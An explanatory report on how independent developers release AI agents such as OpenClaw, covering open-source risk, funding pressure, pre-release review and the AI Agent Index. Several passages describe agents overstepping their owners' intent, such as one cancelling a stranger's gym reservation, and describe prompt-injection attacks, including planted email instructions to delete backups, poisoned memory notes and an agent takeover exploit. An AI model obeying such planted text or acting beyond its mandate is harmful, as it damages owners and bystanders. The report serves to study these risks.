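Reading an agent's harness code shows who may message the agent and which commands need approval, but not whether the model will delete a backup because an email says to, so a reviewer has to test the model and harness together. Casper and colleagues found public information about outside safety testing for only six of the 67 systems they examined, although 33 had published code. Some developers may have tested without saying so, but the gap is too wide to treat open code as evidence of testing.

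### What an open harness adds

Marginal risk is the extra harm that a release makes possible, beyond what people could already do without it. Steinberger defends OpenClaw largely on this basis. He says that using OpenClaw is "not much different" from running Claude Code or Codex with their permission checks switched off, and that every serious engineer he knows does this. When people begged him to shut down Moltbook, the social network for agents, he replied that his technology had made it easier to build but that anyone could have created it.

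He is probably right about skilled users. An engineer who wanted an unattended agent in November 2025 could connect one to a chat app in an hour, as Steinberger had. But his comparison doesn't account for less skilled users. An engineer who switches off the checks in Claude Code knows they exist. Steinberger met newcomers on Discord who asked him what a terminal was. He told them they shouldn't be using OpenClaw yet, but they installed it anyway. Most of them could not have built an equivalent, so OpenClaw added nearly all of the risk they faced, mainly from accidents and attacks by strangers.

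OpenClaw also combined existing parts in a way that changed how people used them. A coding agent typically works while a programmer sits in front of it. OpenClaw accepts messages from chat apps and wakes itself at intervals to check for things to do, a feature called the heartbeat. Steinberger agrees that this is only a scheduled task, but says that rearranging familiar things can be all the "magic" a product needs. Such a combination can also expose people to risks they did not face before, even if none of its parts is new.

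If every developer justifies a release by pointing to existing tools, the releases can together make a technology much easier to misuse, even if each adds little. The deepfake developers, for example, argued that their project made no difference because rival apps existed, and the makers of those apps could have said the same.

Publishing an agent's code has different effects from releasing the agent. If Steinberger had given OpenClaw away as a closed program, the same newcomers could have installed it with the same default settings. Publishing the code also let outsiders repair the program and distribute modified copies, and let companies sell easier installation. Nobody has measured whether this did more harm than good. For a harness that depends on a provider's model, the default settings and ease of installation probably matter more to ordinary users than whether they can read the code.

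### Who is responsible for later use

The deepfake interviews are the closest study of how open-source developers think about misuse. Widder and colleagues chose deepfakes as an extreme case, since a 2019 survey had found that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography. The project's leaders opposed such uses but believed they could do little about them, citing "Freedom 0", the free-software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. Others compared the software to paint or Photoshop, whose makers nobody blames for an offensive picture. Many also thought the technology would spread whatever they did.

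Widder and colleagues point out that the leaders had more choice than they admitted. One leader who regretted having no control over users had helped choose the licence that gave up that control. The project refused technical help to anyone making pornography and banned people who asked for such help. But one leader saw evidence of pornographic use in crash reports and tried to ignore it, because the reports helped him improve the software. Outside pressure had more effect. The leaders published their statement against unethical use after Google had removed the project from search results and GitHub had put it behind a login page. The software engineer Coraline Ada Ehmke has since asked whether justifications like theirs are true or only "comforting fictions".

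Steinberger shares some of these views. "The cat's out of the bag," he said of the newcomers who ignored his advice. He was annoyed when researchers reported settings as vulnerabilities even though his documentation told people not to use them, but he came to accept that they counted because the software allowed them. Still, he made security his next priority and said he would not simplify installation until he could recommend OpenClaw to his mother. He accepted responsibility for faults in the software more readily than for what users chose to do with it.

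Widder and colleagues similarly separate harm from faults in the code, which openness helps people find and fix, from harm in use, which can happen even when the code works perfectly. An agent blurs this distinction because the software chooses some of its own actions. When the agent at the gym cancelled a stranger's reservation, its owner had not necessarily chosen that action, and no line of the harness specified it. In such a case, both the open-source developer and the owner can truthfully deny having written the behaviour.

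Professional developers also pass responsibility along. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that developers left the main responsibility to users, even if they were responsible in other ways. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 people who build agents at IBM. Fifteen described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or lay outside what they saw as their job. One said, "I'm the tech guy," and left the remaining problems to the organisation. Another thought an office worker would be to blame if the agent worked badly, but a colleague objected that nobody should lose a job over an agent's mistake.

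IBM has an ethics board and other teams to consider such questions, although nine of the interviewees said that agents were too new for established guidance. A person working alone can pass responsibility only to users, the model provider or volunteers. Researchers have largely overlooked independent developers. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) interviewed 20 builders of software-engineering agents but recruited mainly from large technology companies. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 people, about a third of them freelance or independent developers, but asked how they use coding agents, not how they build and release their own. Most of the evidence about independent agent developers therefore comes from the few who became famous, often speaking after critics had attacked their projects.

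## How does commercial pressure reach a small agent project?

Commercial pressure here means any prospect of money or a job that gives a developer a reason to release sooner, grow faster or make an agent more convenient. It can affect people who have never sold anything, because a popular free project can lead to investment or a career. Steinberger was losing money on OpenClaw when Meta and OpenAI tried to hire him. By autumn 2026 he worked for OpenAI, a charity looked after the project, and Red Hat and Tencent were paying engineers to maintain it.

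### Investors and paid hosting

About six months after Richards published AutoGPT's code, his company raised venture capital, as young technology companies usually do. Investors led by Redpoint Ventures put in $12 million in October 2023, betting that a famous but unreliable program would become a working product.

Browser Use, an open-source tool that lets an agent operate websites, attracted investors soon after it became popular. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that its founders, Magnus Müller and Gregor Žunić, had raised $17 million in a round led by the venture firm Felicis. Anyone can run the code for free, and the company charges for a version hosted on its own servers.

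Venture firms expect many of their investments to fail and rely on a few very large successes to cover the losses, so they want companies to grow quickly. Their money can also pay for a security engineer, whom most hobbyists could not afford. The size of a funding round doesn't show how much of the money goes to safety work.

Selling a hosted version gives a company reasons both to add safeguards and to leave them out. The company holds its customers' logins and could lose those customers after a serious breach, while someone who gives code away has no sales to lose. But the company also earns more when people use the agent more, and every approval prompt gives them a reason to use it less.

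Steinberger could probably have raised money too. In February 2026 he wrote on his blog, steipete, that people were asking how to invest and that he could see OpenClaw becoming "a huge company". The prospect didn't excite him because he had already built a company.

### Hiring the founder

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta approached Steinberger first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, according to trend. Steinberger spent a week in San Francisco talking to the major laboratories, which showed him unreleased research. On 15 February he announced that he was joining OpenAI. He wanted to build an agent that "even my mum can use", and believed this would require the newest models and much more thought about safety.

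OpenAI and Steinberger did not disclose the terms, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI «απλώνεται» στην Κίνα μέσω της σύμπραξης με την OpenClaw*, a Greek news report. Roytburg wrote of a "six-figure-plus" offer, but presented this only as likely. The change in Steinberger's resources is clearer. He estimated that he used $10 million of tokens at OpenAI in September 2026, which is at least 500 times what he had been losing each month on OpenClaw. Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, said that not everyone in their audience had such a budget and that not all of this use was productive, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*. The estimate covers Steinberger's use of AI at OpenAI, so it doesn't show how much anyone spends on OpenClaw.

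A company that hires a founder gets the person who best understands the product without having to buy it or support its users. OpenAI does not own OpenClaw's technology, as *OpenClaw’s ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* (2026) reports. Altman still expected the work on personal agents to "quickly become core to our product offerings", according to Help Net Security's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI*.

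The hire may also influence programmers who have no contact with OpenAI. They have seen a hobby project attract three of the industry's largest companies in under three months, and Meta has since bought Moltbook. Both projects' developers succeeded by attracting a crowd quickly, and there is little sign that careful testing before release would have brought them a better offer. No one knows how many people publish agents in the hope of being noticed.

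### Outsiders who sell the project

OpenClaw's permissive licence lets outsiders make money from the software without involving Steinberger. About two weeks after OpenClaw went viral, AI.com was advertising a hardened version of it that nobody could yet try. AI.com's founder, Kris Marszalek, had paid $70 million for the domain, according to Willison.

Another company, amazee.ai, was selling a product that people could try, whereas the scammers who sold a cryptocurrency token during OpenClaw's renaming offered buyers no product. In Mirantis' press release *amazee.ai Launches Managed OpenClaw Hosting for Secure, Sovereign AI Agent Deployments*, amazee.ai promised an isolated environment for each deployment, control over where data is stored, and certified compliance. These are the seller's own claims, but they show that some buyers will pay for protection.

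Outsiders like these can put pressure on a developer who earns nothing from their sales. A customer who loses data through a badly made copy may blame OpenClaw, because that is the name they know. Once a hosting company offers installation in under a minute, newcomers may see the original's slower, more careful setup as a defect.

### From hobby to foundation

OpenAI was already sponsoring OpenClaw when Steinberger took the job. The OpenClaw Foundation launched in July 2026 as a 501(c)(3), a US charity that cannot distribute profits to private owners. In the launch announcement, OpenClaw introduced its first full-time team of six engineers, including Koc as chief architect, and four people working on partnerships, finance, community and recruitment.

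The University of Michigan is the foundation's largest donor. The foundation also names OpenAI, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company as major donors, but gives no amounts. Most US charities must file an annual return that the public can read, so the foundation's total income should eventually become known, although the public version does not have to name donors.

The foundation wants to be the "Switzerland of AI", a neutral place where any company's model can work. But Steinberger, an OpenAI employee, still makes the decisions, "especially the technical ones". He also leads Claw Labs, a team inside OpenAI that works on improvements for both organisations. If the maintainers had to decide which model to recommend as most resistant to prompt injection, OpenAI would have money at stake. This doesn't show that he favours OpenAI, which has promised to keep the project open and independent,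 but users have to rely on that promise as well as on the foundation's legal form.

Other sponsors also worried about control. In a September 2026 statement, Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software, described a common fear that a single corporate backer will tighten a project's licence or move free features into a paid version. When Steinberger considered selling a workplace edition, he feared he would be tempted to do the same. A neutral foundation makes such a change less likely, and even if it happened, people could keep using the code already published under the MIT licence. But sponsors still choose which safety work to pay for.

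### Who pays for the safety work, and what they gain

Several sponsors contribute labour or tools instead of, or as well as, cash. VentureBeat describes Nvidia's NemoClaw as an enterprise wrapper around OpenClaw that adds Nvidia's Nemotron models and OpenShell sandbox. Customers can run those models on their own hardware, and Nvidia sells chips for that hardware. At the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said every company head should have an OpenClaw strategy, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia turns OpenClaw into an enterprise platform with NemoClaw*.

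| Sponsor or partner | Contribution | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Money, model use, its Codex Security tool and the first version of OpenClaw Enterprise | Steinberger's work on its own agents, and a business version that its staff already use |
| Nvidia | The OpenShell sandbox and engineering for OpenClaw Enterprise | Wider use of its models and chips |
| Red Hat | A dedicated team with a core maintainer, Sally O'Malley | Technology for its Red Hat AI products |
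| Microsoft | Code for OpenClaw and closer integration with Windows | A base for Microsoft Scout, its own workplace agent |
| University of Michigan | The largest donation | A leading role in agent research through its new Institute for Agentic Computing |

Tencent's maintainers work on security, stability and ClawHub, the marketplace for skills. The company has also set up a direct channel for the project and its internal security team to share vulnerabilities. OpenClaw spread quickly in China, where the search company Baidu planned to offer it inside its main app, so Tencent probably has its own users to protect. Blacksmith, a smaller partner, provides computing capacity to test new versions.

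These contributions probably help users who pay nothing, since a repair to the shared code protects everyone who installs the update. But the sponsors have most reason to fund work that helps organisations adopt agents, such as audit records, employee permissions and secure password storage. Employee permissions are less useful to someone running OpenClaw on a home computer. No sponsor has a strong commercial reason to pay to protect the stranger whose gym reservation an agent cancelled, because that person is not their customer.

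### Why a developer might skip a worthwhile review

The following example uses invented figures. A developer can pay for a safety review before releasing an agent, but the delay would cost $50,000 in lost business. The review would reduce the chance of a $1 million harm by 20 percentage points. Its expected benefit is 0.20 × $1,000,000, or $200,000, so society's expected gain is $150,000 after subtracting the cost of the delay.

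Now suppose the developer would bear 5% of the harm, through lost reputation and time spent on repairs, while users and strangers would bear the other 95%. The review is then worth only $10,000 to the developer, who loses $40,000 by doing it. A developer who considers only their own costs will release without the review.

A review pays for the developer only if *s* × *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *s* is the developer's share of the harm, *p* is the reduction in its probability, *H* is its size and *C* is the cost of the review. With these figures, *s* would have to exceed 25%. Competition can increase *C*. If a rival were about to launch and the delay would cost $150,000, the review would still be worthwhile for people as a whole, but it would pay for the developer only if *s* exceeded 75%.

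The same calculation shows what could help. A hosting company that would lose its customers after a breach bears a larger share of the harm. A sponsor that pays for an audit reduces the developer's cost. A customer who will sign a contract only after a review can also make the review worthwhile, if the contract is worth more than $40,000 to the developer.

Real developers rarely know these numbers. The possible harm depends heavily on how many people will use the agent, which Steinberger could not have known in November 2025. A $50,000 review might reasonably seem excessive for a program with a few dozen users. The review is clearly worthwhile once the program has 100,000 users, but by then the public already has the software.

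### Speed, growth and convenience

Investors can check a project's stars and downloads every day, but they can't see an accident that a review prevented. A developer seeking money therefore has a reason to work on growth first. Even the foundation, which has no shareholders, opened its launch announcement by claiming that users were creating 4.5 million new "claws" a week.

Growth and safety can also conflict over default settings. If a sandbox blocks the first task a newcomer tries, they may give up on the agent. When OpenClaw 2.0 came out with stronger isolation, Franzen judged that it could now address many of the security concerns that had inspired rival projects, "but not necessarily by default". Owners who never open the settings may not get the full benefit of the stronger isolation.

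Releasing quickly also limits how long anyone can spend checking each version. OpenClaw had made 136 releases by early May 2026, about six a week, which left little more than a day for each. *OpenClaw Had a Rough Week*, a post listed on OpenClaw's *Peter Steinberger* page, covers problems around two releases dated 24 and 29 April. The project had no full-time staff of its own at the time.

But OpenClaw was not a business in those months. Steinberger had turned down the chance to build a company around it, yet he was still publishing almost daily with settings that favored convenience. Enthusiasm and demands from users can apparently produce the same haste as investors, so commercial pressure does not explain every review that a small team skips.

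### When customers demand security

Paying customers can also push a project to become safer. Large companies were wary of giving hundreds or thousands of agents access to internal data, according to *OpenClaw’s ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities*. Osawa and Drew wrote that OpenClaw faced a choice at that stage between remaining an experimental project and becoming something companies could rely on.

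The foundation's main response is OpenClaw Enterprise, which it announced on 29 September 2026. The project began inside OpenAI, which donated it to the foundation, and Red Hat and Nvidia then helped develop it. Lin (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that organisations mainly asked for stronger common standards of security, safety and governance before they would fully adopt agents. The platform lets administrators control agents from a central place and puts hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted work. It also combines sandboxes and detailed permissions with checks by a language model. Any organisation can use it for free.

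This is good evidence that business customers influenced the project's priorities, but it is too early to tell whether the result is safe. IT-Administrator reported that, at the announcement, the foundation considered the platform ready only for internal trials, with version 1.0 due later in the year. Red Hat and OpenAI were among the companies testing it. The announcement's one endorsement came from RJ Marsan, an OpenAI employee, who praised an agent that can trace a fault, write a repair and merge it into the company's code. The speed and capability that impressed him would also make a mistake spread quickly.

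Employers can also impose limits that hobbyists wouldn't choose. Steinberger told trend that he gives his personal agents a lot of freedom. At work, each agent has a "guardian", a second agent that must approve actions such as sending files. This isn't a substitute for a sandbox, because text that fools one model might also fool its guardian.

An unpaid hobbyist may review least of all, even though nobody is waiting to buy the software and a delay might take up only some spare time. In the invented example, the review saves the developer $10,000, so a delay that cost $5,000 would be worth accepting. But the hobbyist needs the skill to do the review or the money to hire someone else. Steinberger had no investors and no security team when OpenClaw took off.

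### What research shows about startups

Studies of AI startups that predate current agents support both sides of this argument. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people from organisations that earlier research had largely neglected, including startups. The interviewees faced many of the same ethical problems as large technology companies, but with fewer resources, no in-house research team and a greater risk that the organisation would fail. These conditions help explain why a team might postpone a review, but the interviews can't show how often that happens.

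Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) surveyed 225 AI startups for *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* and found that 58% had adopted a set of AI principles. Startups with institutional funding beyond the seed stage were more likely to have them, which counts against the idea that investors simply discourage responsible practice. Startups that shared data with large technology firms or had dealt with European privacy law were more likely to have taken costly steps to follow their principles, such as discarding training data or turning down business.

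This fits the view that outside demands can make a small company more careful, but other explanations are possible. Investors may choose companies that are already well organised, and older companies have had more time to raise money and write principles. A company can also adopt principles without testing its product. The 2026 studies of agent builders provide little evidence on this question because none focused on startups.

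None of these studies isolates commercial pressure as a cause of weaker review. A better test would compare similar agent projects that narrowly won or missed a place in a startup funding programme, and record what each team checked before its next release. OpenClaw's history can't replace that comparison, because its sponsors, paid staff and business customers all arrived within a few months, while hundreds of security researchers were examining the code.

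## What safety review takes place before release, in large labs and in small teams?

Hundreds of security researchers have examined OpenClaw, but most started after people had installed it. Pre-release review means any testing, threat analysis or outside examination for safety or security before the public can use a version. A few labs do a lot of this work and publish the results. A solo developer may skip it, or may test carefully without recording the results, so the evidence is mostly about what developers publish.

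### How a laboratory reviews an agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, visits websites, fills in forms and runs commands for its user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's safeguards and tests.

OpenAI starts from a written policy, the Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each. In biology, a model counts as "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but treated the launch as High as a precaution and turned on the matching safeguards. A policy written in advance is most useful when a result is worrying but inconclusive, as it was here, because a developer without one has to decide what the result means just when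 they most want to release.

OpenAI then tested the agent's capabilities in cybersecurity and autonomy. The cybersecurity tests included "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text, and simulated networks called cyber ranges. OpenAI did not disclose the data for these tests, so outsiders cannot repeat them. The autonomy tests included PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce published AI research, and questions from OpenAI's interviews for research engineers. OpenAI also checked for jailbreaks, false statements, unfair treatment of different groups and breaches of its usage policies. The capability tests help estimate the harm a malicious user could do, but they give an ordinary user little idea of whether the agent will misread an email and delete the wrong folder.

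Outside organisations did some of the red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran biological tests on the agent and tried to defeat its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, including those in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI describes this work as ongoing and not tied to one launch. It also works with CAISI, a US government centre, on the security of agents. These testers have expertise that a company may lack, but none of them can block a release.

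ChatGPT Agent's harness also has protections. The agent works in a virtual computer on OpenAI's servers, with limited network access, and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as making a payment. It also cryptographically signs its web requests, so a website can confirm where they came from. Staufer and colleagues found no other agent that did this. OpenAI published its test results in a system card, a report on an agent's or model's tests, risks and safeguards.

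Some laboratories also release an agent in stages. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code on 24 February 2025 and made it generally available on 22 May. A limited release reduces the number of people an undiscovered fault can affect. But the first users are still members of the public using real files, so a preview partly replaces testing before release with testing on them.

Even this much review does not prevent serious incidents. Claude Code was the only agent for which Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight of their safety categories, and one of those entries reported that attackers had used it in a cyber-espionage campaign.

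### What small projects publish

A small project rarely has a system card. It may have a front-page warning, a security file, automatic code checks and default settings, each of which protects users in a different way.

Auto-GPT's frank warning about broken code may have put off some people who wanted a finished product. But users could not learn from it which faults to expect, or what the agent might do to their files if it went wrong.

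By convention, a project's SECURITY.md file explains how to report a vulnerability privately. It may also list the versions that maintainers still fix and the behaviour they count as a fault. The file is useful only after someone has found a problem, so it prepares a project for review after release. A project can have a good SECURITY.md even if nobody has tested the agent.

Automatic checks run when someone changes the code. They can repeat tests that the developers wrote earlier, look for components with known vulnerabilities, or catch a password left in a file by mistake. These faults look much the same in any program. A check on the code can't show whether an agent will obey malicious instructions planted in an email. To find out, the developer would have to write a test that runs the agent on such an email, probably many times, because the model may respond differently on each run.

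Default settings are the only protection on this list that works for users who read nothing, although strict ones can put newcomers off.

Three projects that became popular give some idea of what existed early on and what came later:

- *Auto-GPT* had its front-page warning in 2023 and gained automatic checks on contributions later.
- *OpenClaw* had no security team when the crowd arrived in January 2026. Repairs followed outsiders' reports, and the project also wrote down a trust model, which states whom the software trusts.
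- *Browser Use* offered its paid cloud version from January 2025. By the end of that year it accepted vulnerability reports through GitHub and recommended a sandbox without requiring one, according to the AI Agent Index's *Browser Use* entry. The agent still had no step at which a user approved its actions.

In the first two cases, the developers built a working program, it attracted a large following, and most of the security work came later. They may still have done some checks beforehand. The entry gives no date for Browser Use's reporting route, so it may have existed from the beginning.

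Anyone can use a project's public history, which normally keeps a dated copy of each file, to find out when a developer first told people where to report a fault or when they changed a risky default. Willison worked out the dates of OpenClaw's many names this way. The history would not show what the developer had tested before the first upload.

### Two attempts to count safety information

The best counts come from the two editions of the AI Agent Index. For the first, Casper and colleagues searched the web, academic papers, benchmark rankings and existing lists of agents between August 2024 and January 2025. They collected 33 items of information about each system from public sources, then asked its developers for corrections, and 36% replied. Of the 67 systems, 13 had a published safety policy, five had published internal safety evaluations and six had published external ones. Most of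 the systems with formal testing came from a few large companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The 2025 edition covers fewer agents in more detail. Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to find 95 candidates and kept 30. Each agent had to plan its own route to a goal, act through tools, handle a range of tasks and be usable by people with no programming skill. Either the agent or its developer also had to be prominent. An agent could qualify as prominent with 10,000 web searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, and a developer with a valuation of $1 billion or membership of certain industry safety groups.

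Seven of the researchers divided 45 items of information by subject, so that one person judged a given item for every agent, and a second person reviewed each answer. They wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they had confirmed that something did not exist. They did not test the agents.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the snapshot | 31 December 2024 | 31 December 2025 |
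| Systems | 67 | 30 |
| Developers who replied | 36% | 23% |
| Safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
| Internal safety results | 5 (7.5%) | 5 (17%) |
| Outside safety testing | 6 (9%) | 3 to 8 (10% to 27%), depending on the count |

The higher shares in the second column are poor evidence that developers became more open during 2025. The first edition included 18 academic systems, while the second selected well-known products and rich companies, and such companies are more likely to have a department that writes policies. A fair test of progress would require following the same agents from one year to the next.

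Eight of the 45 items in the 2025 edition concern safety. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists them as guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties (rewards for reporting faults) and known incidents. The researchers checked these eight items for 30 agents and found no public information in 135 of 240 cases. Information was missing in 66% of cases for business agents, 60% for agents that operate a browser and 44% for chat assistants with tools.

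According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Nine of the 30 agents in the index had published results on capability benchmarks, but some of those nine had no published safety results.

### How reliable are the 2025 figures?

The 2025 edition contradicts itself in a few places. Its main findings list four agents with their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Its case study of ChatGPT Agent says that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have one.

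The two counts probably use different standards. For Claude Code, Staufer and colleagues cite the system card for its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5. The card's section on misuse of agents gives useful information about agent behaviour, but the card is for the model. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is a separate problem because it is not listed under that name among the AI Agent Index's 30 agents. Four is therefore a fair count of cases where a developer published something about how an agent behaves, but too high as a count of separate system cards for the 30 agents.

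The paper's figures for outside testing are harder to reconcile. It reports no information for 23 agents, which leaves seven, but counts only three with documented testing: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. A chart in the appendix shows 22 blanks, which leaves eight. If the individual entries are right, three is too low. ChatGPT Agent's entry names SecureBio, and Claude Code's cites a red-teaming benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which brings the total to five. A sixth, HubSpot's business agent, had a penetration test, in which a hired specialist tries to break into a system, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

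A stricter count could also exclude some agents. The researchers' instructions were to ignore tests of a model alone, but the outside tests in the AI Agent Index entry for ChatGPT are tests of GPT-5. Between three and eight of the 30 agents had outside testing, depending on what counts as the agent and what counts as safety.

The appendix chart and the text also differ on other totals, by smaller amounts. The chart has 21 blanks for internal safety evaluations, while the text counts 25 agents with no internal results, perhaps because four developers described their tests without reporting the results. The chart has 133 blanks in total, while the text gives 135.

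A more important problem is that the total counts "no known incidents found" as missing information, although that is the correct answer for an agent that has never had an incident. This accounts for 22 of the blanks. Removing the item leaves about 113 blanks out of 210, or 54%, compared with 56% before. The share is still 54% if the item on benchmarks, which mostly concerns ability, is also removed. With either change, developers had still published nothing on more than half of the safety questions.

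### Browser Use and Manus beside the laboratories

Of the agents in the 2025 edition, Browser Use is the most similar to the projects that independent developers release. It began as free code, but by the end of 2025 it was a company with investors. The table compares it with two agents from large labs, using the entries that Staufer and colleagues compiled.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Claude Code | Browser Use |
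|---|---|---|---|
| User approval | Needed for sensitive steps, such as a purchase | Needed by default to edit files or run commands | None |
| Containment | Virtual computer on OpenAI's servers | Writes only inside its starting folder; the user can turn on a sandbox | Sandbox recommended |
| Internal safety tests | Biology, cybersecurity, autonomy, jailbreaks and others | Section on agent misuse in the model's system card | None found |
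| Outside tests | SecureBio | Gray Swan's benchmark | None found |
| Reporting faults | Reward programme for biological risks | Disclosure programme | GitHub Security Advisories |

Six of Browser Use's eight safety answers are "None found", including the one for recorded incidents. The company does have a SOC 2 report, which business customers often ask for. For this report, an outside accountant examines how a business protects its customers' data. The accountant can confirm that few employees have access to stored passwords without finding out whether a web page can make the agent send one to a stranger.

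The security company Adversa AI has since scored the desktop version of Browser Use. Its *Browser Use Desktop Agent Security Risks* gives the product 3 out of 15 for defences. The company found a sandbox for code and a feature that removes passwords and similar secrets, but no filter on incoming text and no approval step. All three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta were present. Adversa AI's *ChatGPT Agent Security Risks* gives OpenAI's agent a 9 for defences. Adversa AI uses its own scoring system, so its description of the missing controls is better evidence than its scores. That description also agrees with the Index entry on approvals.

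The two companies also differ in how they treat people who never chose to use an agent. OpenAI signs its agent's requests so that websites can recognise them. Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past tests meant to keep automated visitors out and browses "like a human". This feature helps customers but disadvantages website owners, an effect that a review limited to the user's safety would not cover.

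Even less safety information was public about Manus, an agent from the startup Butterfly Effect. Staufer and colleagues found public information on only one of eight safety items. That item was apparently a report of a problem, because they also list Manus among the eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. If so, they found nothing public about its guardrails, sandboxing or safety tests. Obscurity does not explain the missing information, since Manus was on sale to the public and had attracted a great deal of attention.

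But Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that trains its own models, shared last place with Manus. Perplexity is also far larger than a hobby project, and its Comet browser works with almost no supervision. Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection, but the researchers found no safety evaluation or outside test of Comet. In 2025, others found several ways to attack the browser with planted text. The clearest divide is therefore between a handful of leading laboratories and nearly everyone else, including some wealthy companies, so a small team that publishes no safety tests is following normal industry practice.

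### Missing information and missing review

Both editions record what developers publish, but a company may test an agent for months and keep the results private, perhaps because they would help an attacker or a competitor. The 2025 researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They also searched mainly in English and Mandarin. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, only one had a published safety framework, and the researchers warn that the others may have frameworks that are not public.

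A company can also publish a policy and do little to follow it. Casper and colleagues refused to rank developers in their database, partly because they worried that developers would supply limited, selective information to look good.

Leon Staufer, lead author of the 2025 edition, told the University of Cambridge that transparency and governance frameworks for agents are "dangerously lagging". His data support the claim about transparency well, but they are weaker evidence about how carefully companies govern agents in private. They also don't measure how much harm the missing information has caused.

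The Index's larger limitation is that it leaves out most independent developers. The 95 candidates for 2025 included several open-source agents, including AutoGPT, OpenHands, Aider, Cline, Skyvern and OpenManus, but Staufer and colleagues selected none of these. The paper does not explain individual exclusions. AutoGPT had far more than the required 20,000 stars, so it was probably excluded because it was a set of tools for building agents. The rule against agents that only write code would exclude some of the others. OpenClaw was five weeks old at the cutoff and was not a candidate.

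An agent with 200 stars would normally fail the popularity test as well, so nobody can use these figures to estimate how many hobbyists test their agents before release. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that smaller agents may follow different patterns. Their developers might well publish less about safety, since nobody pays them to write reports. But one developer who knows the whole program could explain its risks more frankly than a large company's lawyers would allow.

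### What a model provider's tests do and do not cover

The model provider has already done some of the expensive safety work for a small developer. If a provider has trained its model to refuse to help with biological weapons, the model will usually refuse inside another developer's harness too. Training can also make the model less likely to follow planted instructions. No hobbyist could afford to repeat this work. Nearly all the agents in the 2025 edition rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a few well-tested models protect a very large number of users.

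Many of the safeguards in a lab's agent are in its harness. Claude Code asks for permission before it edits a file, and it limits where it can write. Another developer can pay to use the same Claude model and connect it to a harness that does neither. The model's system card would still be accurate, but the developer's agent would lack some of the protections in Anthropic's own.

A good result for the model is not enough, because even a small chance of failure adds up over repeated attacks. If a model follows a hostile instruction with probability *q*, and *n* such instructions reach it in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, assuming the attempts are independent. If *q* is 1%, the chance is about 5% after five attempts and about 63% after a hundred. Real attackers can learn from their failures, which would make the risk higher.

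The provider can estimate *q*, but only for the tools and prompts it tested. The harness developer strongly influences *n* by deciding whether the agent reads every incoming email or only messages from its owner. The developer also decides how much damage one success can do, so two agents with the same model can carry very different risks. An agent that can only draft replies might embarrass its owner, while one that can send mail and delete files might ruin her business.

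Safety tests can also miss harm that depends on an agent's memory. Suppose the website owner's assistant reads a planted sentence on Monday, saves it in its notes as one of her preferences, and acts on it on Thursday during an unrelated job. A test that starts each task with an empty memory would pass this agent, because nothing harmful happens on Monday and the note would be gone before Thursday's task. Skills can also escape review before release, since the owner may install one that neither the provider nor the developer has seen.

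The parties who could test the combination each lack some of the information or control they need. Staufer and colleagues describe this problem at HubSpot, where business customers assemble their own agents on the company's platform. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the model. OpenAI has an advantage with ChatGPT Agent because it controls the model, the harness and the computer the agent works on. An independent developer usually controls only the harness, and once the code is public, users can change that too.

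Testing the finished agent is still possible, but each result soon goes out of date. Browser Use works with a range of models, and nine of the 30 agents let users choose between providers. A developer who supports five models and publishes a new version every week would create 260 combinations of model and version in a year, not counting added tools or skills. A small team can't test them all, but it could test the model and settings that most new users will get, and repeat those tests when either changes.

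## What has gone wrong after small teams released agents?

Outsiders began reporting serious faults in OpenClaw within days of the January 2026 surge. A competent security test before release would probably have caught some of them. A review of OpenClaw's code would not have prevented other failures, which came from skills that strangers uploaded, a website built for the agents, or an agent's actions in someone's inbox.

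### Two ways to take over an OpenClaw agent

On 26 January the security company Ethiack aimed Hackian, its automated attack tool, at a running copy of OpenClaw. Hackian took an hour and 44 minutes to confirm a way to take over the agent, according to the timeline in Branquinho's *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (2026). A second company found the same fault by scanning the source code (depthfirst, *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)*, 2026). The fault, numbered CVE-2026-25253 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

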